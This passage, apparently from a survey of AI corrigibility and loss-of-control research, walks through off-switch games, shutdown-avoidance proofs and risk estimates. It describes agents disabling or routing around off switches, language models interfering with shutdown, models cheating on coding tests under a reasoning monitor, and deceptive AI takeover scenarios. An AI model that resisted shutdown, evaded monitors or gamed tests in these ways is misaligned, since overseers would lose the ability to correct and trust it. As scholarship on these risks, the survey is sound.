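Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case she is in and never makes a mistake, she will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does best by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than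 acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The robot prefers to wait only because it is trying to help the human and treats her decision as evidence of what would help. If it regarded her decision as a random event unrelated to U, waiting would give it an expected payoff between −2 and 0, which is no better than the 0 it gets from switching off. The game therefore suggests how to build an agent that is not indifferent to humans, but it doesn't show how to control one that is.

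Human mistakes weaken the incentive. If the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, waiting is worth:

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 20 = 6 − 14e

With a 10 per cent error rate, this is 4.6. It reaches zero when e is 3/7, or about 43 per cent, and above that the robot does better by switching itself off. This example uses a constant error rate to keep the arithmetic simple, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes.

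The robot in this example tolerates many mistakes because it is so unsure. As it becomes more confident that the action is good, it tolerates fewer:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, no errors | Error rate at which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
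| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a robot that is certain about what a human wants will reliably defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Little is lost when a robot stops deferring if it is right about what people want, but if it is certain and wrong, they cannot correct it when they need to.

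A machine that learns about people will usually become more certain over time, so its reason to defer will fade. Designers could keep it artificially unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledged that the robot in their game can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision whether to switch it off. If it could learn just as much by disabling the switch and studying her, it would earn the same payoff of 6 as by waiting for an error-free human. If the human erred 10 per cent of the time, it would earn more by disabling the switch than by waiting.

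The game belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). An online analysis, *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, relaxed three of the game's assumptions: that it is played once, that the human is rational, and that asking for her feedback carries no penalty. Minor changes to these could produce a robot that doesn't defer. In the table, a robot that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.2 by waiting, so it would stop asking if the penalty for asking were larger than that.

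The same analysis suggested that nearly corrigible behaviour might still protect people from the worst catastrophes, and the arithmetic partly supports this. If the bad outcome were −2,000 instead of −20, acting would be worth −10.1 to a robot that was 99 per cent sure, and waiting would remain its best option until the human's error rate reached about 33 per cent. A worse possible outcome gives the robot more reason to wait for the human, provided it knows how bad that outcome would be for people.

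### Faulty beliefs and misleading signals

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when designers make a mistake in a robot's reward function. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. This robot prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it and whatever it learns about her. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is catastrophic, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative, and the human would be better off without the robot, whatever instructions she gives.

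Adding a shutdown option makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey, because the faulty robot expects no gain from obeying. Carey found that a hard-coded switch helps. If the robot always shuts down on command, the human can ask for the safe action and then switch off any robot that starts on the risky one, for an average gain of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch. The simple form of utility indifference that Carey tested also fails if the robot can gain even slightly by going around the switch, for instance because it has another use for the switch's parts.

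Carey concluded that an off switch should work even when nearly everything else in the system is wrong. That standard rules out designs that depend on the robot having the right beliefs about human preferences, though a small, separately checked module could in principle meet it. Soares and colleagues had made a similar point in 2015 with the example of an agent whose programmers want it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and learn from people which to use, but still resist everyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

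Others think some disobedience is desirable, because people make mistakes and a robot that always obeyed would repeat them. The disagreement is about whether the person at the switch or the robot's model of that person is more likely to be wrong. If a toddler can switch off a self-driving car, the toddler is more likely to be wrong. But the designers of the first superintelligence would have no experience of building one, so trusting its model of the person at the switch is much harder to justify.

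The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) argued in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a robot might refuse to defer even if its designers had made no programming error. Neth noted that the Off-Switch Game relies on something like Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may reject free information because the information could be misleading. Correct updating also takes so much computation that any real machine would have to approximate it, and a machine that knew this could not be certain of updating correctly.

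Neth also argues that a robot may stop asking for human approval if the human's signals can be misleading. Suppose a robot called Rob thinks that booking a hotel for Alice is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always signals her true preference, asking is worth 40.5, because it avoids the one case in ten in which she would dislike the hotel. If her signal is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Alice might mishear the question, lie or misjudge her own wishes more often than that. At any error rate above zero, Rob will stop asking if it is confident enough.

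Rob's decision is reasonable if his initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the Off-Switch Game was meant to avoid having to specify human preferences correctly in advance, and Neth argued that specifying the right initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. He added that one failure to defer could be enough if the robot's action is irreversible.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

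An agent that maximises expected utility can compare being shut down with anything else that might happen to it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley thought this was why it is hard to design an agent that accepts shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents satisfying some seemingly innocent conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of their shutdown button, even at the expense of their other goals.

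*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the situation Thornley considered, in which an agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it, and each choice changes the probability of shutdown. The conditions on the agent include that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and that it plans by working backwards from its later choices. An agent that meets all the conditions acts on its preference between the possible results. It will protect itself if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and press the button if it expects to achieve more by shutting down.

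An exact tie would make the agent leave the button alone, but any small change in its prospects would break the tie. Thornley's solution is an agent that has no preference between some outcomes without being indifferent between them. If someone valued careers in music and law exactly equally, an extra £100 a year from the law firm would settle the choice, but someone who can't decide between the two will probably still be undecided after the offer.

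Thornley applied this idea to trajectories, meaning everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley first called this the Incomplete Preferences Proposal and later the POST-Agents Proposal, where POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

Suppose an agent collects coins and can spend one coin to jam its off switch:

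| | Coins if shutdown comes early | Coins if shutdown comes late | Chance of early shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Jam the switch | 1 | 9 | 1% |

An agent that maximises its expected number of coins will jam the shutdown switch, because doing so raises that number from 6 to 8.92. An agent that compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time will leave the switch alone, because jamming it yields fewer coins whether shutdown comes early or late. The second agent is still good at collecting coins and knows exactly what the switch does.

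This way of choosing does not make the agent maintain its switch. If a storm damaged the switch and repairing it cost a coin, the agent would not repair it, because the repair would leave it with fewer coins at either length. If the copper in the switch were worth a coin, the agent would take the copper. Soares et al. and Carey found the same weaknesses in utility indifference. Designers would need some other way to make the agent maintain its switch.

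Developers would also have to train an agent to have such unusual preferences. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a trajectory length. In a simplified example, an agent plays ten rounds and can make each one short or long. A round done well earns one point, but each repetition of a length multiplies the reward for that length by 0.9. Ten long rounds earn about 6.5 points, while five of each earn about 8.2. If the agent can't remember its earlier rounds, its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then do the round as well as it can. Simple agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated mazes, learned to do both.

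*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), a follow-up to that work, used the same kind of reward on more complex agents. On test environments, they were 11 or 18 per cent more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. The experimenters also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then gave them a kind of choice that they had not met in training, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these changes:

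| | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 to 0.30 | 0.42 to 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.00 |

The second row is impressive, because a model that always gave its most likely answer would almost never interfere. But developers often have models pick answers at random, in proportion to these probabilities. At an average probability of 0.30, a model making ten independent choices would interfere at least once about 97 per cent of the time. The training clearly carried over to a new situation but did not remove the behaviour, and the models were much weaker than the best ones of 2026.

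### Agents that seek shutdown

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson proposed almost the reverse, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, it would have no reason to resist shutdown. People would control the switch and shut the AI down as a reward for useful work. If it became powerful enough to escape their control, it would use that power to turn itself off, which would also warn its developers about what it could do.

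An agent like this might do nothing useful. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design with a negative reward at every moment until shutdown and zero afterwards. This agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very helpful. Carey found the same problem with large rewards for shutdown, since a robot that was working properly would shut down as readily as a faulty one.

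If people refuse to switch the agent off until it finishes its work, it has a reason to work, but also a reason to get itself switched off by other means. Soares and colleagues identified the danger that an agent might do harm to make people turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson argued that their proposal could overcome this danger. In support of their view, people could easily end such a threat by switching the agent off, which they would want to do with a dangerous machine anyway. This is less reassuring if the agent does the damage first to show that it is serious. The goal also needs careful wording, because an agent that wanted to stay off forever would have a reason to make sure nobody could restart it, and the most reliable way might be to get rid of the people who could.

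### Ranked goals and tests on language models

Some proposals from 2025 put obedience above the agent's other goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins by proving that an agent maximising a single stream of rewards cannot meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down and receive nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward and receive a constant amount more than twice as large as anything it could earn without tampering. An agent that only maximises its total reward will therefore tamper.

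The proposed solution is to score the agent's options separately on safety and on the task, and to use the task score only to break ties on safety. No amount of success at the task could then make resisting shutdown worthwhile. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends a similar scale, on which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another, together with incomplete preferences like Thornley's.

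Ranking makes it more important to define the safety scores correctly, because the agent will sacrifice everything else for them. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Developers would also have to train a neural network that follows the ranking, even in situations that did not appear in its training.

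*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes training a model to be corrigible and giving it no other goal. Without another goal, U<sub>N</sub>, the model would not face the conflict that Soares and colleagues had noticed between pursuing that goal and maintaining the off switch. The paper lists possible methods, such as rewarding a formal measure of corrigibility and searching for prompts that make the model resist, but it is a research plan and reports no results.

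*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn a given goal into a version that accepts updates, and tests it by prompting three language models to pursue the new version. The models had to write code that passed a series of tests. They knew that another model was monitoring their reasoning and, if it caught them planning to cheat, would have them shut down before they could submit any code. With the original goal, they sometimes tried to avoid being shut down, and the transformed goal greatly reduced such attempts.

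The models still cheated about nine times in ten, whichever goal they had. This is consistent with the purpose of corrigibility, which is to let people stop and repair a misaligned system. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether training could make a model corrigible, because the models were following a prompt, and a different prompt might have undone the effect. Tools such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests, now also let researchers test for resistance during realistic work.

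### Why there is no general test for harm

If no design can be trusted completely, people might try to check each program before running it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that this is impossible in principle. They called a machine containable if some control procedure stops it whenever it would harm humans and lets it run otherwise. Such a procedure needs a test, Harm(R, D), that always correctly determines whether program R will harm humans when run on input D.

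The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

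1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I affects nothing outside the computer.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. A perfect test for harm, applied to the new program, would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. No program can do this for every T and I, so no perfect test for harm exists.

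For example, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether a program written to run this search and then do harm would ever reach the harmful step.

The theorem rules out a single test that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. A program that adds two numbers and stops is plainly harmless, and deleting the last step of the prime number program makes it safe. Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also cite, rules out a general test for any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Engineers nevertheless verify train-scheduling software, because they write it in a form they can check.

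Alfonseca and colleagues replied that such methods work only for very restricted programs, while a superintelligence would be able to run any program and would take the state of the world as input. Their argument is a good reason to expect verification to be extremely hard, but it goes beyond what they proved. A machine that can run any program may still have limits that people can prove. For instance, if it can only send answers from an approved list, people can know what it might send without predicting its calculations. The proof also assumes that the machine has at least one operation that harms people. Removing every such operation would be very difficult if the superintelligence could talk to people, since it might persuade them to do the harm themselves.

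Their definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires, because the control procedure must let every harmless program run. A drug regulator can't determine the safety of every possible molecule, but it can refuse to approve a drug until somebody has shown that it is safe. A controller could likewise block every program it cannot prove safe. It would reject many harmless programs, perhaps including every superintelligence worth having, but it would not let a harmful program through.

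People can also stop a program without predicting what it will do. Someone whose computer freezes can turn it off without knowing whether the program would have finished. This works only if people notice the harm in time, which was Wiener's concern, and if the program doesn't prevent them from acting. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem does not establish whether a machine could be built to let people stop it. They accepted that people safely use billions of programs that nobody has proved harmless, and wrote that computability theory cannot settle whether a superintelligence would be as safe in practice.

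Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made a stronger claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Nobody fully controls a dog or a large company, in the sense of guaranteeing everything it does, but owners can still call off their dogs and courts can close companies. In the four-step claim, loss of control means that people can no longer stop, correct or redirect a system. To conclude from Yampolskiy's claim that people will lose control in this sense, one would need to show that every possible design for a corrigible superintelligence must fail.

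Nobody has shown this. Soares, Carey and Neth found faults in particular designs, and Carey's hard-coded switch worked in his model as long as the robot could not get around it. Yampolskiy's position is more persuasive as a claim about the burden of proof. After more than a decade of work, no published design meets all five of the 2015 requirements for a superintelligent system, and it is reasonable to ask developers for a design that does before they build such a system.

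## Whether loss of control is inevitable, 2021 to 2026

Nobody has published a design for a superintelligence that would reliably accept correction, but people might still keep control. Developers might never build a system powerful enough to threaten human control, or they might catch a dangerous one in time. Since 2021, several writers have tried to estimate the probability of the full chain of events that would lead to loss of control. They largely agree on the steps but disagree about which one is unlikely to happen.

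### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Karnofsky helped run. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) considered AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what power over people would gain them. They could still be worse than people at many other things, so they need not be superintelligent.

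His argument has six premises about what happens by 2070. He gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
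| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises and rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to over 10 per cent. A change to one premise could account for that, since raising the probability that safe systems are harder to build from 40 to 80 per cent would double the result. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent.

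Carlsmith's total is low mainly because he doubted that the danger would arise by 2070. He gave the first four premises together a probability of about 14 per cent. If all four were true, he thought there was a 40 per cent chance that people would permanently lose power. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of everyone losing power, and he thought the world might act after it.

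The premise about permanent disempowerment combines the last two steps of the four-step claim, that the AI wins and that the result lasts. A reader who gave an AI an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of then keeping power would reach the same 40 per cent as a reader who reversed the two figures. Carlsmith also separated control from welfare. If an AI seized power because it cared about people and thought it could look after them better, people would still be disempowered, and only the last premise would be in doubt.

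He did not assume an intelligence explosion or a single winner. He argued that many misaligned systems could compete with each other and still leave people powerless, just as chimpanzees are powerless even though no one human rules the world.

A long chain of premises can bias the estimate downward, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Six premises at 90 per cent each multiply to 53 per cent. People may also fail to imagine properly what the world would look like if the earlier premises had come true. Carlsmith tested this by compressing his argument into three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent. The product was 4.6 per cent, close to his original estimate, though he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in six steps. He also noted an upward bias, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

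### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky (2022) thought disaster far more likely. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would gladly accept a powerful AGI that could carry out some great feat of engineering and had a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He believed developers were not on course to achieve even that.

He did not claim that the problem was insoluble. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that work, he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Scientists usually find such methods by trying things that fail. Yudkowsky argued that they could not do this with a system able to kill everyone, and his argument runs as follows:

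1. Developers must do their training and testing on systems too weak to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure with a stronger one.
2. A much more capable system has new options and may think in new ways. Some problems will appear only then, and others will return after developers thought they had fixed them.
3. The methods must therefore work the first time on a kind of system that nobody has been able to test safely.
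4. Developers can't avoid this by building only weak systems, because somebody else will build a strong one.

Yudkowsky expected five other developers to reach a dangerous level within two years of the first. If each of the six had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting alignment right, the chance that at least one got it wrong would be 47 per cent. He concluded that the first developer to succeed would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stopped everyone else. His example, which he said he did not recommend, was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. An AI that could do this would be very dangerous if misaligned.

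Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the lead author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compared the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test its parts on the ground for years, but after launch they can't bring it back to fix whatever the tests missed.

Almost nobody disputes that people cannot learn from a mistake that kills them all. But the argument depends on the last two steps of the four-step claim and does not support them. If people could contain a powerful misaligned system after a failure, they could try again. Yudkowsky thought they could not, because a sufficiently intelligent system would soon stop needing human infrastructure. In his example, the system orders custom proteins by email and uses them to start building microscopic machines, which spread around the world and kill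 everyone at the same moment. The argument is therefore much weaker for a system that needs years of visible construction before it can do without people.

### What developers can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He saw very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of their future if powerful misaligned systems were running on a server farm.

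Christiano accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt, but he argued that researchers can learn useful things before it. They can build and study small models of alignment failures. They can also set standards for understanding the inside of a neural network and test whether they meet them. Developers keep training as capability rises, so each new system is only somewhat stronger than one they have already studied.

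How much this helps depends on whether people notice failures. Suppose that capability rises in 20 small steps and alignment has a 2 per cent chance of breaking at each one. If nobody notices a break, the chance of completing all 20 steps with alignment intact is 67 per cent. If people find and repair nine breaks in ten before taking the next step, the chance rises to 96 per cent. But if the systems hide their faults so well that people find only one break in ten, it rises only to 70 per cent.

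Yudkowsky argued that faults may stay hidden because a system may learn to behave well in order to deceive its developers. He guessed that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would appear only after deception did. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance, in systems too weak to be dangerous, and that if they solve it, they can go on to study the later problems. If they don't, he argued, deception will be enough to cause disaster, so the later problems will make no difference.

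In 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill and other reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made objections similar to Christiano's. They expected AI to improve gradually, with useful warnings along the way, and to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares held that gradual progress does not remove the problem, because there is still a first moment when AI systems could win if they tried. A misaligned system has reason to behave until that moment but may not afterward. Gradual progress makes it more likely that people will understand the system by then, but it doesn't give them a second attempt.

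In 2021, Carlsmith gave three reasons why warnings might not be enough. First, people may notice a problem without being able to solve it. A developer who penalises a system for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. Second, more capable systems are better at predicting what people will catch, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. Third, some developers may continue even when everyone knows the risk. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but greenhouse gas emissions are still a problem.

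Carlsmith also gave examples of people limiting their use of a technology. Accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer nuclear power stations, and governments have refrained from human cloning mostly for ethical reasons. A frightening failure by an AI system could lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban that would previously have seemed impossible. Such responses take time, so they are less likely to come fast enough if AI research becomes automated.

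Automation could also help safety. Christiano argued that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Yudkowsky and Soares doubted this, arguing that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous and that people would have no good reason to trust its solution. Replying to a version of this objection in 2022, Christiano wrote that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. This is true of mathematical proofs but less clear for alignment methods, because people also need to check whether a method will work on systems stronger than any they have tested, so they still face the problem of the first attempt.

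*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces much of the dispute to differing views on the speed of AI progress and on aligning AI with ordinary machine learning methods. Discussion of the review raised the intermediate possibility that AI might improve gradually until it could do research on its own, and then jump to superintelligence. In that case, Christiano would be right about most of the history of AI, but people might still have very little time at the end. His plan would depend on people being able to pause when AI can do research but is not yet far beyond human ability.

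Christiano thought that being able to learn in advance made the scientific problem easier, but that the institutional problem was "vastly harder" than it would otherwise be. When a bridge falls down, its engineers have to change their methods, but companies can sell useful AI products without solving alignment, so they may not have to solve it until it is too late.

### Capability without power

Both sides of that dispute expect AI systems to become powerful enough that misaligned ones could overrule people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, deny that this has to happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate capability (what a system can do) from power (its ability to change its surroundings). They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can prevent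 the systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep AI under control with methods that engineers already use. An AI system would have access only to the data and tools it needs for its task. Circuit breakers would stop it automatically when it crossed a safety threshold, and designers would make its actions reversible where they could. Auditors would test it before and during use. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either approve everything without thinking or lose out to a faster competitor. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI.

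*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later summary of that view, describes a long causal chain between increases in AI capability and their effects on society, with many points where people can intervene. For example, if a company asks a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and the robot steals them, the company will shut it down and redesign it. The company will not put that robot in charge of a factory, let alone give it the means to turn the planet into paperclips.

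The paperclip example is a good answer to concerns about a machine that takes instructions too literally, but a treacherous machine would obtain the paperclips lawfully and wait for a chance to pursue its own goals. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem and point out that developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AIs to help detect its lies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their theses, including the claim that control is enough without alignment. If the AIs used to detect deception are also misaligned, adding more of them may not help.

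Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI won't be more intelligent than people who work with AI. They grant that chess is an exception, since a player with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its advice, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. In particular, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

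They gave little weight to tests in which AI tried to persuade people to believe a claim or donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people lose nothing by believing a claim and often give to charity willingly. Persuading a technician to disable a safeguard would be a harder test. If AI can do that, human judgement will be a poor last barrier.

Two exceptions are important for control. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures, yet weapons are among the most direct means of taking power. Their argument about slow adoption also applies only to systems that need permission. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up mostly about misuse by people, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.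 An AI that escaped from its developer wouldn't have to wait either.

For such cases, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began to spread, companies wrote better software, paid people to report weaknesses and repaired them faster, and governments didn't ban the internet. Automated tools that find weaknesses far faster than an unaided person have been freely available for years, and they are now used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the same approach for hospitals, power grids and orders of synthetic DNA, but they admit that governments have invested too little in it.

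Resilience directly counters the claim that loss of control would be irreversible. If hospitals can run without the network and engineers can restart the grid by hand, people keep some means of recovery whatever an AI does to their computers. Resilience works best against harm that doesn't adapt. Carlsmith observed that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. A misaligned agent might study people's recovery plans and attack them first.

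Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show this. They compare it with an asteroid that, early in 2025, had an estimated 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. But a risk that is speculative in this sense can still be large. Astronomers could also measure the asteroid's path years before any impact, whereas researchers studying a system that hides its aims might not learn that the risk was real until the system took over.

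### Four chances to survive

Another way to approach the question is to assume that disaster will happen and ask what could prevent it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), analyse an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, and Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways for each to fail:

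- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them.

Yudkowsky would say that all four will probably fail. Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their hope in something like the last. Christiano hopes to give AI systems better goals before they become too powerful, and he stressed that alignment can succeed in many ways, so its prospects don't depend on any one plan.

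Cappelen and colleagues use the four stories to roughly estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity. If the stories are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the probability that all four fail is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 per cent. If each has only a 10 per cent chance, it is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent.

The stories are probably not independent. If AI progress is very fast, governments have less time to agree on a ban, and developers have less time to align their systems or learn to supervise them. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is favourable, in which case each story has a 90 per cent chance of working, or unfavourable, in which case each has a 10 per cent chance. Each story taken alone still has a 50 per cent chance. But when one fails, this is evidence that the world is unfavourable, so the next is less likely to work:

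| Chance that the story works, if those above it have failed | Independent | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 50% | 50% |
| A ban | 50% | 18% |
| Safe goals | 50% | 11% |
| Detection and disabling | 50% | 10% |
| **All four fail** | **6%** | **33%** |

The shared cause makes disaster about five times as likely, even though the estimated probability of each story stays the same. Correlation can also help people. For instance, if an alignment failure caused a frightening accident, a ban might become more likely just when people needed one.

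Counting ways to survive has the opposite bias to counting premises. A writer who lists ten independent ways to survive and gives each a 20 per cent chance will put the probability of disaster at only 11 per cent. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a commentary on Cappelen and colleagues' paper, notes that debates about AI usually begin by assuming that humanity will survive, whereas the paper reverses this. The starting point shouldn't affect people's estimates, but it probably does.

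The risk also depends on the period considered. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc points out that Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. If alignment has a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously in each century, the risk is about 0.5 per cent over 50 years and 26 per cent over 3,000 years. In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that people could deter vastly more powerful AIs the way countries now deter each other.

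None of these figures is the probability of losing control. If an extremely powerful AI spares people only because of its own goals, they survive but may be unable to correct it. If the four chances are independent and each is 50 per cent, AI becomes extremely powerful in a quarter of cases, and people cannot detect and disable a dangerous system in half of those cases. People would lack that form of control in 12.5 per cent of cases, twice the 6.25 per cent probability that humanity is destroyed. The probability of losing control would be lower than 12.5 per cent if some of those AIs accepted correction anyway.

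### Losing control without a takeover

In most of the scenarios discussed so far, AI systems take power against people's wishes. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any system seizing it. They think even small, steady improvements in AI could cause this, so their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or planned deception.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) starts from the fact that companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond their votes and purchases, because they may stop cooperating with an institution that treats them badly enough. If AI does the work, the institution can manage without them. A government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies and relied on automated police would have much less reason to listen to its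 citizens, even if nobody had changed the constitution.

Each loss of influence can lead to others. Companies with more money can spend more on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to get laws passed that would keep jobs open to human workers. Culture may change too, as AI systems write more of what people read.

Competition drives the process, because a manager who insisted that humans make the decisions would only help competitors grow. Suppose that companies run entirely by AI start with 5 per cent of the economy, and that their output grows 10 per cent a year relative to everyone else's. They reach half of the economy after about 31 years and 95 per cent after about 62. At 30 per cent a year, they reach 95 per cent after about 22 years.

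Kulveit and colleagues connect this to earlier work. In 2019, Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which society uses machine learning to get better at achieving what it can measure and neglects the rest. Critch and Russell (2023) described automated companies that come to prefer dealing with one another because they can complete trades faster. If automated industries could together sustain themselves, they would no longer need people, which Critch and Russell thought could end in human extinction.

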